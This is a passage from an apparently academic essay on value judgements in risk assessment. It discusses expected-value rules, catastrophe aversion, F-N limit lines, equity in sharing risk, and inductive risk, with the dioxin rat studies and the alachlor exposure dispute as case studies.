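- It doesn't show whether the danger is concentrated on a few of the exposed people or spread among many. WHO expected about 2,200 of the 4,000 projected Chernobyl deaths to be among 200,000 emergency and recovery workers.
- It doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the same people who may be harmed. Whether one person's benefit can make up for another person's risk is a further question, which the next section takes up.
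- It doesn't show whether the decision-makers asked the exposed people for their consent, or whether they stood to profit from the exposure themselves.

An analyst could report much of this as fact, since there are records of who owns a plant, who lives beside it and who signed the permit. The value judgement is whether these facts should affect how serious the risk is, or only whether it is fair to impose it. Someone who takes the second view can still measure risk by the total and treat fairness separately.

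### Reporting several figures side by side

Analysts can avoid choosing a single denominator by reporting several. Coal statistics can include deaths per ton, per miner and per hour, and a Chernobyl table can have three rows. EPA proposed a graph for benzene with individual risk on one axis and the number of people exposed on the other. Officials could draw limits on individual risk and total cases on the same graph and see which sources met both.

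Reporting both the highest individual risk and the expected number of cases gives readers much better information, and sometimes it settles whether a policy reduced risk. EPA's controls on coke plants reduced the highest individual risk from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000 and the expected cases from about 2 a year to 0.05 a year. An official who cared only about the most exposed person and one who cared only about the total number of cases would both call that an improvement.

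When the measures disagree, however, listing them all doesn't produce a single ranking, and neither did naming the unit of harm. The regulator in the factory example still has to put one measure first before choosing a filter. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) draws a political conclusion: "Whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution to the problem". That is too strong for the coke plants, where both measures agreed, but it fits the choice between the filters.

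Reporting every measure can also make that choice harder to see. EPA acknowledged that if it weighed all the measures case by case, the public might find its reasons hard to understand and its decisions inconsistent. A rule based on a single number is cruder, but its priority is clear.

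## Why multiply probability by severity?

Once analysts have agreed which harms to count and in which population, they still need a rule for combining the possible accidents into one figure. Supporters of the usual rule, probability times severity, argue that following it does the least harm over time and that consistent choice requires it.

### The long run

Suppose a safety agency is responsible for 2,000 independent hazards. A thousand of them each have a yearly probability of 1 in 100 of killing one person. The other thousand each have a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 of killing 20 people. The agency can afford to eliminate half of the hazards. If it eliminates the most probable accidents, it will prevent about 10 deaths a year. If it eliminates the hazards with the most expected deaths, it will prevent about 20. In any one year, the first policy could prevent more deaths by luck. Over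 50 years, the first would prevent about 500 deaths and the second about 1,000, and luck would almost never reverse that order.

Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, also points out that expected values are additive, so engineers can assess each part of a plant separately and add up the results. They couldn't do this with the most likely number of deaths, which might be zero for every part even if the plant has a serious accident every few years.

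The long-run argument is much weaker for rare disasters. Hansson quotes a 1985 estimate that the worst reactor meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people, had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, and contributed only about 2 per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. With 400 reactors in operation, we would expect one such meltdown every 250,000 years, so no society will last long enough for its losses to approach the average. The argument also assumes that the hazards are independent. If one earthquake could set off hundreds of the agency's hazards at once, the yearly totals would vary far more.

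### Consistent choice

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence of expected values that also covers decisions people make only once. They began with a few conditions, or axioms, on how a rational person ranks gambles:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- No outcome is so bad that they would refuse even the tiniest chance of it, whatever they stood to gain.
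- If they are indifferent between two outcomes, replacing one with the other inside a gamble makes no difference to them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. Such a person chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, called its utility, multiplied it by the outcome's probability and added up the results.

The theorem is about utilities, but risk assessors usually multiply probabilities by deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a lottery ticket that has a 50 per cent chance of winning €100. Someone can consistently value the ticket at only €30, even though the expected winnings are €50. For that person, €30 has half the utility of €100.

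In the model that Hansson calls "objectivist expected utility", the number of deaths replaces utilities. This works only if a thousand deaths are exactly a thousand times as bad as one. The axioms of expected utility theory allow this substitution but don't require it.

### A thousand deaths at once

Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people will die. Each amounts to one expected death, but he holds that there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other. An analyst could express such a view by raising the number of deaths to some power before multiplying by the probability. With an exponent of 1.2, for example, the first risk scores about 3.98 and the second about 1.58.

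| Severity of N deaths | 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to the power 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 10 deaths |
| N | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| N to the power 1.2 | 3.98 | 1.58 | 1,000 deaths |
| N squared | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 deaths |

All four rows are consistent with the axioms. No accident record could show which is right, because the analyst's choice of exponent doesn't affect how many people died in each accident.

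Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss examples that support opposite conclusions about whether people should face a risk together. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose from four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one will die. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four will die, so the expected number of deaths is again one. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then there would almost certainly be nobody left to grieve. The US president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately so that one accident can't kill both.

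Cass Sunstein compared three problems that each involve 200 expected deaths: a certainty of 200 deaths, an even chance of 400, and a one in a million chance of 200 million. He would give priority to the last, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

Part of Sunstein's argument could be about facts. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would also lose most of its doctors, farmers and officials, and many survivors would die as a result. An analyst could add these later deaths to the total and leave the exponent at 1. But even after counting them all, the analyst would still have to decide whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

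Surveys don't settle the exponent either. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13, people tended to accept the more catastrophic option, in three they tended to avoid it, and three were mixed. The choices were all hypothetical, and some answers depended on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but only 22 per cent did when it described the same results as deaths.

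### Limit lines

Engineers can keep large and small accidents apart by drawing an F-N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. It is a version of the curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single number. Regulators can then draw a limit line on the same graph and ask whether the curve stays below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form of the line:

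F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α sets the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and TU Delft calls the line "risk neutral". If α is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, and the line is "risk averse".

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on a line with a slope of 1, so one such line can pass through both of Hansson's risks. A line with a slope of 2 that just allows a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, so it rules out Hansson's larger accident, which is a hundred times more probable.

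TU Delft describes a Dutch criterion for installations such as chemical plants, with a C of 0.001 and a slope of 2. It allows a yearly frequency of up to 1 in 1,000 for accidents with at least one death, 1 in 100,000 for at least 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for at least 100. Authorities use the line as a reference. They can accept an installation that exceeds it if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when an installation stays below it.

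The height of the line also depends on a judgement about large accidents. TU Delft shows that the Dutch value of C corresponds to a national limit proposed by an advisory committee on flood defences. The committee added the expected number of deaths per year to k times the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of deaths varies, and required the total to stay below 100β. It proposed a k of 3 to express aversion to large accidents. The factor β depends on how voluntary an activity is and how much the people at risk gain from it. With a k of 3, a β of 0.03 and 1,000 installations, C is 0.001. With a k of 1, it would be nine times as high.

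Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two imaginary plants show how this can happen under the Dutch criterion:

- Plant P can have only one accident, which would kill 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000. The line allows 1 in 100,000, so P fails.
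- Plant Q can have an accident that kills one person, with a yearly probability of 98 in 100,000, and another that kills nine, with a yearly probability of 1.2 in 100,000. Both points on its curve are just below the line, so Q passes.

Yet Q causes about ten times as many expected deaths as P. Q is also worse if we square the number of deaths in each accident, the weighting that a slope of 2 seems to express. The plants get these results because an analyst compares each plant's curve with the line one point at a time and never adds up the harm.

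Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators assign a severity to each size of accident and minimize the probability-weighted average, called the expected disutility. This would remove the inconsistency, and regulators who wanted to avoid large accidents could still give them extra weight. But someone would have to choose that weight, as they do the slope now.

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

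A rule based only on the number of deaths also ignores how the danger is shared. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983) examines four ways of exposing two people to risk, each with a total of one expected death. The table describes them as tosses of a fair coin.

| Arrangement | First person's risk | Second person's risk | Chance that both die | Chance of the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
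| One toss decides whether both die or neither dies | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| One toss decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A separate toss for each person | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The first person dies for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is the same in all of these arrangements, and each person's risk is the same in the first three. But someone who wants people to share the same fate will prefer the toss that kills both or neither, while someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe will prefer the toss that kills exactly one.

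In Sarin's illustration, the choice depends on the weights the analyst gives to equality of outcome and to severity, which rises with the square of the number of deaths. If the weight for equality is more than a quarter of the weight for severity, the toss that kills both or neither is the best of the first three options. If it is less than a quarter, the toss that kills exactly one is best, and at exactly a quarter the three are equally good.

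Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, had already shown that a preference for sharing risks equally conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. The two-person case gives the idea of the proof. Suppose that someone thinks it fairer to toss a separate coin for each person than to let the first person die for certain. Call the severity of one death s₁ and of two deaths s₂. The separate tosses have a 50 per cent chance of one death and a 25 per cent chance of two, so if they are less bad than one certain death:

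0.5 × s₁ + 0.25 × s₂ < s₁

This simplifies to s₂ < 2 × s₁, so two deaths together must be less than twice as bad as one, which corresponds to an exponent below 1 in the earlier table. Someone averse to catastrophes believes that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one, and nobody can consistently hold both views.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, gave people a similar choice between the certain death of one unidentified member of a population of N and an independent 1 in N risk of death for each member. Keeney's kind of equity favours the independent risks, but the results suggested that most people preferred to avoid the possibility of several deaths. This is one of the three results in Rheinberger and Treich's list that showed an aversion to catastrophes.

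Keeney's result depends on people's risks being independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example in which two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and therefore a 1/8 chance of dying together. If a policy changes both risks to 3/8, the chance that they die together could be as high as 3/8 or as low as zero, depending on whether the same events threaten them both. So equalizing risks need not make a catastrophe more likely. The conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophes remains when the policy also exposes people to the same hazard, such as a hurricane or industrial accident.

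Sarin reports a different objection from the economist John Broome. Suppose one of two people must die. Choosing the first person and tossing a coin both lead to exactly one death, so any severity measure based only on the number of deaths scores them the same, but most people would consider the toss fairer. This is also a problem for the axioms, because if the two deaths are equally bad, the last condition in the list above implies that the toss is exactly as bad as choosing one person outright. Someone who thinks the toss is better must reject that condition or count unfair treatment as a harm in its own right.

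*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) measured the fairness of the process separately from the fairness of the outcome. But no analyst can satisfy every plausible idea of fairness at once. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examined six fairness conditions for a society of two people and found that only some combinations were compatible.

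### One person's benefit and another's danger

Analysts who compare a technology's total risks with its total benefits add up gains and losses across people as well as across outcomes. Hansson (2000) objects in *Seven Myths of Risk* that, under this method, a large enough benefit to others can justify any danger to one person. His example is a polluting industry in Sweden that benefits the whole country while the people living nearby bear all the health risks.

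Suppose a factory earns €50 million a year, shared equally among ten million people, and exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year. If the analyst values a death at €10 million, the expected harm is €10 million a year and the net benefit is €40 million. But each neighbour receives €5 a year and bears a risk that the analyst would price at €10,000.

Hansson contrasts this way of thinking with the Pareto standard in economics, under which a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He finds the combination especially hard on poor people, because rich people can object under the Pareto standard to giving them money, while standard risk analysis can use rich people's gains to justify putting poor people in danger. Hansson's contrast is too sharp for economics as regulators practise it, since EPA's analysis of turbines also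 weighed some people's costs against other people's health.

Utilitarians, who judge policies by total welfare, reply that adding up gains and losses is a way of treating people as equals, because it gives the same weight to a given gain or loss whoever experiences it. If a small group's losses could never be outweighed, its members could block a water supply or a vaccine that would save thousands of others. Utilitarians can also object to the factory example because they add up welfare rather than euros, and €5 may add almost nothing to the welfare of someone already well off.

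John Harsanyi gave this view a formal basis. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey explains that Harsanyi's 1955 theorem links the utilitarian sum to the requirements that society rank risky policies by expected utility and that it base this ranking on each individual's expected utility. Fleurbaey also describes two rival approaches and says that welfare economists have not reached a consensus.

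Contractualists ask whether the people affected could agree to a risk. Requiring everyone's actual agreement would be unworkable, since any resident could stop everyone else from driving through town. Philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their position in society. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much depends on the details. A decision-maker must either expose one person to a 90 per cent chance of death or expose each of 100 people to a 1 per cent chance.

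Harsanyi assumed that people in this imagined situation would think they were equally likely to end up in any position. If the one person belongs to the group of 100, the first option gives everyone a 0.9 per cent chance of death and the second gives them 1 per cent. They would choose the first, which also has fewer expected deaths (0.9 compared with 1). John Rawls assumed that they would have no idea how likely they were to end up in each position, and would make the worst position as good as possible. If we define a position by its risk, they would choose the second option, because it exposes nobody to a risk above 1 per cent.

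Hansson thinks such thought experiments are of little use for judging real risks. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right can normally be overridden only when doing so is in the person's own interest. Drivers endanger one another but also gain from being allowed to drive, so a fair system of traffic can be acceptable to each of them. The factory's neighbours could demand a similar arrangement, in which each person's benefits outweighed that person's risks. An analyst would still have to multiply and add to check this, but would do so separately for each person.

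### Is the expected value neutral?

In decision theory, someone is "risk neutral" if they are indifferent between gambles with the same expected loss. Risk neutrality is itself a value judgment, although the word "neutral" can suggest that the analyst has added no values of their own. The rule is attractively simple because every death counts equally, however many people die in the same accident.

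Multiplying probability by severity takes a side on a question about which people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die. Expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who follows the rule must prefer the second risk. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 before multiplying gives scores of 0.001 and about 0.0011, which reverses the preference. A cautious regulator and a risk-neutral one can therefore accept the same probabilities and numbers of deaths and still choose differently. The rule assumes that every death should count equally, which is a moral principle.

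An objectivist can make a weaker claim, that the expected value measures only how large a risk is and leaves open whether anyone should accept it. Hansson allows that two risks with the same expected value are arguably the same size. But an analyst can describe his original pair in other ways that are just as accurate. The first risk looks larger when judged by the worst outcome (1,000 deaths rather than 10), and the second looks larger when judged by the chance that anyone dies (1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000). Both average one death. Reporting all three figures only describes the risks, but ranking them by the average alone involves a judgement that the other differences don't matter. That judgement is easy to defend for an agency with thousands of small, independent hazards, because its yearly losses stay close to the average, but much harder to defend for a disaster that could happen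 only once.

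## Do value judgements enter the probabilities too?

So far we have taken the probabilities as given. Someone could accept that severity measures, denominators and the rule for adding up deaths involve values, and still hold that the probabilities are plain facts.

### Where the probabilities come from

If engineers have kept good records on a type of valve over decades of use, they can read its failure rate from those records. For a new type of valve, they have to ask experts for an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast to separate probabilities that we can treat as known from those that need continual updating. It adds that, strictly speaking, only idealized dice and coins have probabilities that anyone knows for certain.

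To estimate the probability of a rare accident, analysts need both failure records and a model of how failures combine, and the model can matter more. Suppose a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 100,000 probability of a fire that destroys all three, the probability that they all fail is about 10,000 times higher. An engineer could study each valve's record for years without noticing this shared risk.

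With chemicals, the obstacle is often ethical, because researchers can't give people a suspected carcinogen. Mayo (1988) describes the evidence on formaldehyde. Scientists ran controlled experiments on rats, but for humans they could only look back at cancer rates in various occupations. The treated rats had significantly more nasal cancer, and in 1980 an industry institute reported to EPA that formaldehyde causes cancer in laboratory rats. To estimate a person's probability of cancer from the rat results, someone has to assume how people compare with rats and how small doses compare with large ones.

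### Belief without values

When a probability isn't an observed frequency, analysts usually interpret it as a degree of belief, or how confident a reasonable person would be on the available evidence. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) explains how to measure it with a bet. If the longest odds you would offer that a lake's ice is thick enough for skating are four to one, you think the ice is four times as likely to hold as not, so your degree of belief is 80 per cent.

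Risk researchers often call frequencies "objective" and personal estimates "subjective", but a subjective estimate need not express a preference. Two skaters might both be 80 per cent confident that the ice will hold, and both score an afternoon's skating as +1. One scores a soaking as −1, so her expected value from skating is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she skates. The other hates cold water and scores a soaking as −10. His expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so he stays on the bank. They differ only in how much they mind getting wet. If they had disagreed about whether the ice would hold, perhaps because they had different expectations before they saw it, they would still have been disagreeing about a fact.

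A degree of belief depends on evidence, but some philosophers want a kind of risk that doesn't. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, discuss two neighbours who are about to drill into the walls of their 1970s houses. Both have the same evidence about asbestos, but only one wall contains any. If risk is a probability relative to evidence, both face the same risk. On Duncan Pritchard's rival "modal" account, a risk is greater when less would have to change in the world for the bad event to happen. The neighbour whose wall contains asbestos then has the highest possible risk, whatever he knows. This makes risk independent of anyone's mind, but neither neighbour could use it to decide whether to drill without first finding out what was in the wall.

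### How sure is sure enough?

The classic argument that scientists nevertheless need values comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
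4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure a drug didn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that it was safe, but would demand much less evidence that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. He thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

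Decision theory gives the fourth premise an exact form. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed hazard costs 99 and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of acting against the hazard is (1 − p) × 1, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × 99. Acting is better when:

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/100

A regulator who considers a missed hazard 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of a hazard passes 1 per cent. If a missed hazard were only 9 times as bad, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and if both mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50 per cent. Toxicologists can estimate this probability, but they can't learn how much worse one mistake is than the other by experimenting on the chemical.

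In their own work, scientists usually treat a false positive, a claim to have found an effect that isn't there, as a worse mistake than a false negative, in which a real effect goes unnoticed. A common statistical convention limits false positives to one in twenty when there is no effect, but sets no such limit on false negatives. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should reverse these priorities, since a needless delay is better than a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a strict standard for what goes into the textbooks and a separate one for practical decisions, which can allow officials to act on weaker evidence. This keeps poorly supported claims out of the textbooks, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough for practical decisions.

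### The doctor and the vet

Jeffrey agreed that Rudner's conclusion followed from his premises, but he rejected the first premise. He considered a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. If the probability of contamination is 1 in 1,000, the vet might reasonably go ahead while the doctor refuses, so a scientist can't serve both by either accepting or rejecting the claim that the vaccine is safe. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should instead report the probability and let each user weigh the consequences.

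Rudner had answered this suggestion three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He admitted that his view presupposed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that such a theory would be very hard to use in practice. He also acknowledged that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

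Jeffrey's reply works better for beliefs than for publications. You can be 80 per cent confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a further hypothesis about your confidence. But a toxicologist who publishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 has decided that the data and the model are good enough for other people to rely on, and some of those people may die if the figure is much too low.

### Three readings of the same slides

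Rudner and Jeffrey argued about the last step of an investigation, when a scientist accepts a hypothesis or reports its probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists also risk error when they choose methods, describe data and interpret results, and that they should consider the consequences of error at each stage. Her main example is dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant.

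In 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its results for liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists have read the same liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for EPA in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The number of rats with tumours at each dose changed from one reading to the next. The 1990 reading lowered the estimate of risk, and Maine relaxed its regulation as a result. The seven pathologists who did that reading used a new classification meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the diagnoses by majority vote.

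An imaginary experiment with two groups of 50 rats shows how much borderline cases can matter. In the dosed group, 10 rats have clear liver tumours and 8 have doubtful growths. In the undosed group, 3 have clear tumours and none have doubtful growths. The dosed group has 7 more rats with tumours than the undosed group (14 percentage points) if a pathologist counts the doubtful growths as harmless, but 15 more (30 percentage points) if the pathologist counts them as tumours.

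If the undosed group also had 8 doubtful livers, both pathologists would find 7 extra rats, so a consistent habit would do no harm. For this reason, hiding which group a slide comes from is often a good safeguard. It couldn't fully work for the dioxin slides, because most of the doubtful growths were in the two higher-dose groups, which pathologists could recognize from other liver damage. Douglas concludes that they could foresee whom their mistakes would hurt. Calling doubtful growths harmless could leave the public exposed to more dioxin, and calling them tumours could impose needless costs on industry.

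She thinks values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting dioxin to be safe is no evidence that it is. She also limits the argument to cases where there is real uncertainty and scientists can foresee harm from a mistake.

A pathologist who followed Jeffrey could decline to classify the doubtful growths and report each as, say, 50 per cent likely to be a tumour. The imaginary study would then show about 11 extra rats, with a range from 7 to 15. This would keep the costs of regulation out of the diagnosis, provided pathologists could give reliable probabilities for growths they can't agree how to classify.

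### Is there a safe dose?

In all three readings of the slides, rats that received 10 or 100 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day had significantly more tumours than undosed rats, but rats that received 1 nanogram did not. Toxicologists still disagreed about what this meant for smaller doses.

On a threshold model, a chemical has no effect below a certain dose. This fits the old principle in toxicology that the dose makes the poison. On a no-threshold model, the probability of cancer falls as the dose falls but never reaches zero. That idea came from research on radiation, where a single hit can damage a cell that then starts a tumour, although the body usually destroys the damaged cell first. US agencies made the no-threshold model their default for chemicals that damage DNA in a similar way, which means they use it unless they have good reason not to. Dioxin appears to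 promote the growth of cells that are already cancerous, so it doesn't clearly belong with either ordinary poisons or DNA-damaging chemicals.

The next table shows both models for an imaginary chemical that causes tumours in an extra 10 per cent of rats at a dose of 10 units. With the threshold model, the regulator divides the highest dose with no observed effect by 100, a traditional safety factor. With the no-threshold model, the regulator allows a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the level Douglas gives for US agencies.

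| | Threshold model | No-threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tumours at 10 units | 10% | 10% |
| Extra tumours at 1 unit | 0 | 1% |
| Highest permitted dose | 0.01 units | 0.0001 units |

The permitted doses differ by a factor of 100, but an experiment with 50 rats in each group could hardly tell the models apart. At 1 unit, the no-threshold model predicts that an extra 1 per cent of rats will get a tumour, which leaves about a 60 per cent chance of no extra tumours in a group of 50. Across a million people, the same increase would mean 10,000 more cancers. Larger experiments would help, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

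The dioxin slides also contained some evidence for a threshold. At the highest dose, every liver with cancer showed signs of acute poisoning, as did eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose. The few cancerous livers at the lowest dose and in undosed rats showed none. If the poisoning caused the tumours by forcing the liver to regrow, a dose too small to poison the liver may cause no cancer there. Critics could reply that the poisoning and the cancer occurred together without one causing the other, and that dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs. Countries that assumed a threshold set their dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

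Douglas thinks that scientists should choose between such models partly by asking which mistake would be worse. But a regulator who can put a probability on each model can use both models. If the two are equally likely to be right for the imaginary chemical, the expected risk at low doses is half what the no-threshold model predicts, so a limit of one in a million permits 0.0002 units. Even a regulator who is 90 per cent confident that there is a threshold should permit only 0.001 units, a tenth of the threshold model's limit. Values then enter through the one-in-a-million target, not the choice of model. But the 90 per cent figure has to come from an expert's judgement.

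The projection of Chernobyl deaths across Europe relies on a no-threshold model. If doses as small as the average European's are harmless, many of the projected deaths outside the most contaminated areas will never happen.

### Will the farmer wear gloves?

The probability of harm also depends on exposure, which depends on what people do. In the 1980s, Canadian officials fought over alachlor, a weedkiller that causes tumours in laboratory animals, with its manufacturer, Monsanto. The company, the health department and a review board reached different estimates of how much alachlor farm workers absorbed, partly because they made different assumptions about the workers' behaviour. Brunk, Haworth and Lee (1991) examine the board's figures in *The Alachlor Review Board's Estimation of Alachlor's Risks*, part of a book on the dispute. According to the Canadian Book Review Annual, they conclude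 that even supposedly impartial arbitrators interpret data through their social assumptions, and that debates about risk are "intrinsically political".

How people handle alachlor affects their exposure because the skin absorbs it. CDC's *Biomonitoring Summary* identifies skin absorption as a potentially significant route of exposure for people who apply alachlor or work in treated fields. Suppose a farmer who pours a weedkiller with bare hands absorbs ten times as much as one who wears gloves. An assessor who assumes everyone wears gloves will estimate an average exposure of 1 unit, and one who assumes nobody does will estimate 10. If 60 per cent of farmers wear them, the true average is 4.6.

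How many farmers wear gloves is a question of fact that someone could settle by counting. Sanderson, Ringenburg and Biagini (1995), in *Exposure of Commercial Pesticide Applicators to the Herbicide Alachlor*, measured the exposure of 27 American workers and found 20 times as much alachlor in the air some of them breathed as in the air others did. So "intrinsically political" is too strong for this part of the dispute. But until someone does the counting, an assessor has to assume something, and a wrong assumption hurts either farmers or the manufacturer, depending on the direction of the error. Counting also can't settle whether a safety assessment should protect people who ignore the instructions on the label.

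Assumptions about food raised the same difficulty in the United States. According to the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, EPA estimated in 1984 that alachlor in food posed a cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Two years later, its estimate was five times lower. The agency had stopped assuming that food might contain as much alachlor as the law allowed, and had used Monsanto's data and its own best estimates instead. Assuming the legal maximum helps to avoid underestimating the risk, while using best estimates is meant to give the most accurate figure.

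### The perfect scientist

Pathologists who take a vote and officials who lack data are not ideal reasoners, but Rudner claimed that even a perfect scientist would need values. Dressel (2022) tests this claim in *Inductive risk*. He imagines an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the progress of science above every other aim. The agent must decide, for example, whether to use a certain model. Using it could lead to a true or a false result, and not using it could mean missing a truth or avoiding an error. Each outcome may affect science and the rest of the world.

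Dressel gives the scientific consequences a weight of T and all other consequences a weight of 1 − T. Suppose model A scores 6 for expected scientific benefits and 3 for benefits to the public, and model B scores 5 and 8. If T is 1, only the scientific scores count and the agent chooses A. If T is 0.8, A scores 5.4 and B scores 5.6, so the agent chooses B.

Dressel partly agrees with each side. The agent can set T at 1, and so can in principle choose without weighing the effects on the public. Dressel accepts that values may have shaped the general aims of science, but he denies that the agent must consult them again for each decision. He also thinks that a perfect scientist with a clear scientific preference for A should keep to it. But if A and B are equally good for science, he thinks the agent should choose the one that is better for the public, since science loses nothing, and would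 be blameworthy for tossing a coin instead. Such ties may be fairly common, because scarce or conflicting evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 30 to 40 per cent.

The concession to value-free science follows partly from how Dressel describes the agent, as someone who by definition puts science first and so will not sacrifice a scientific benefit for a public one. A toxicologist working for a regulator has a different job, and Dressel allows that real scientists may sometimes let ethical concerns override scientific ones, as long as they present the result as an ethical choice.

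He also finds a gap in Douglas's safeguard against wishful thinking. She lets values affect only how much evidence a scientist demands, but when one error is far worse than the other, the evidence can become irrelevant. If a missed hazard is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, then by the earlier calculation one should act once the probability passes about one in a billion. Almost any suspicion would meet that threshold, and further research would rarely change the decision.

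### Reporting all the uncertainty

The most practical defence of value-free probabilities extends Jeffrey's proposal. Scientists could publish the results for all three readings of the slides under both dose models, and leave the decision to officials. The official division between risk assessment and risk management, which a later section examines, relies on a similar idea. If all six results fall on the same side of a regulator's threshold, it doesn't matter which one the scientists would have chosen. Anyone asking only whether high doses of dioxin gave these rats liver tumours could ignore the pathologists' disagreements.

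However, the number of results soon becomes unmanageable, since a study that involves ten independent yes-or-no judgements has 1,024 possible versions. Scientists make many such judgements before they write anything up, and Douglas points out that officials never hear about some of them. Disclosing a choice may not be enough either, because, as Dressel notes, readers can seldom work out what a study would have found with a different model. Scientists who report a range must also decide how wide to make it and which models to include. The Reactor Safety Study reported ranges, but its reviewers found them far too narrow. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that scientists who advise policy-makers cannot avoid value judgements, for fundamental practical reasons.

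Even an honest range of probabilities may leave an official unsure what to do. Suppose a hazard's probability is between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, and the official should act if it is above 1 per cent. An official who uses the midpoint, 0.8 per cent, will do nothing, while one who prepares for the worst will act. The cautious official is following a version of the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule for cases in which nobody can justify a single probability. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic as a general rule. He thought such caution was sometimes wise, but he knew of no account of when it was.

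## Do experts and the public disagree about facts or about values?

In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, put nuclear power first. A group of 15 experts put it 20th, below bicycles and food preservatives.

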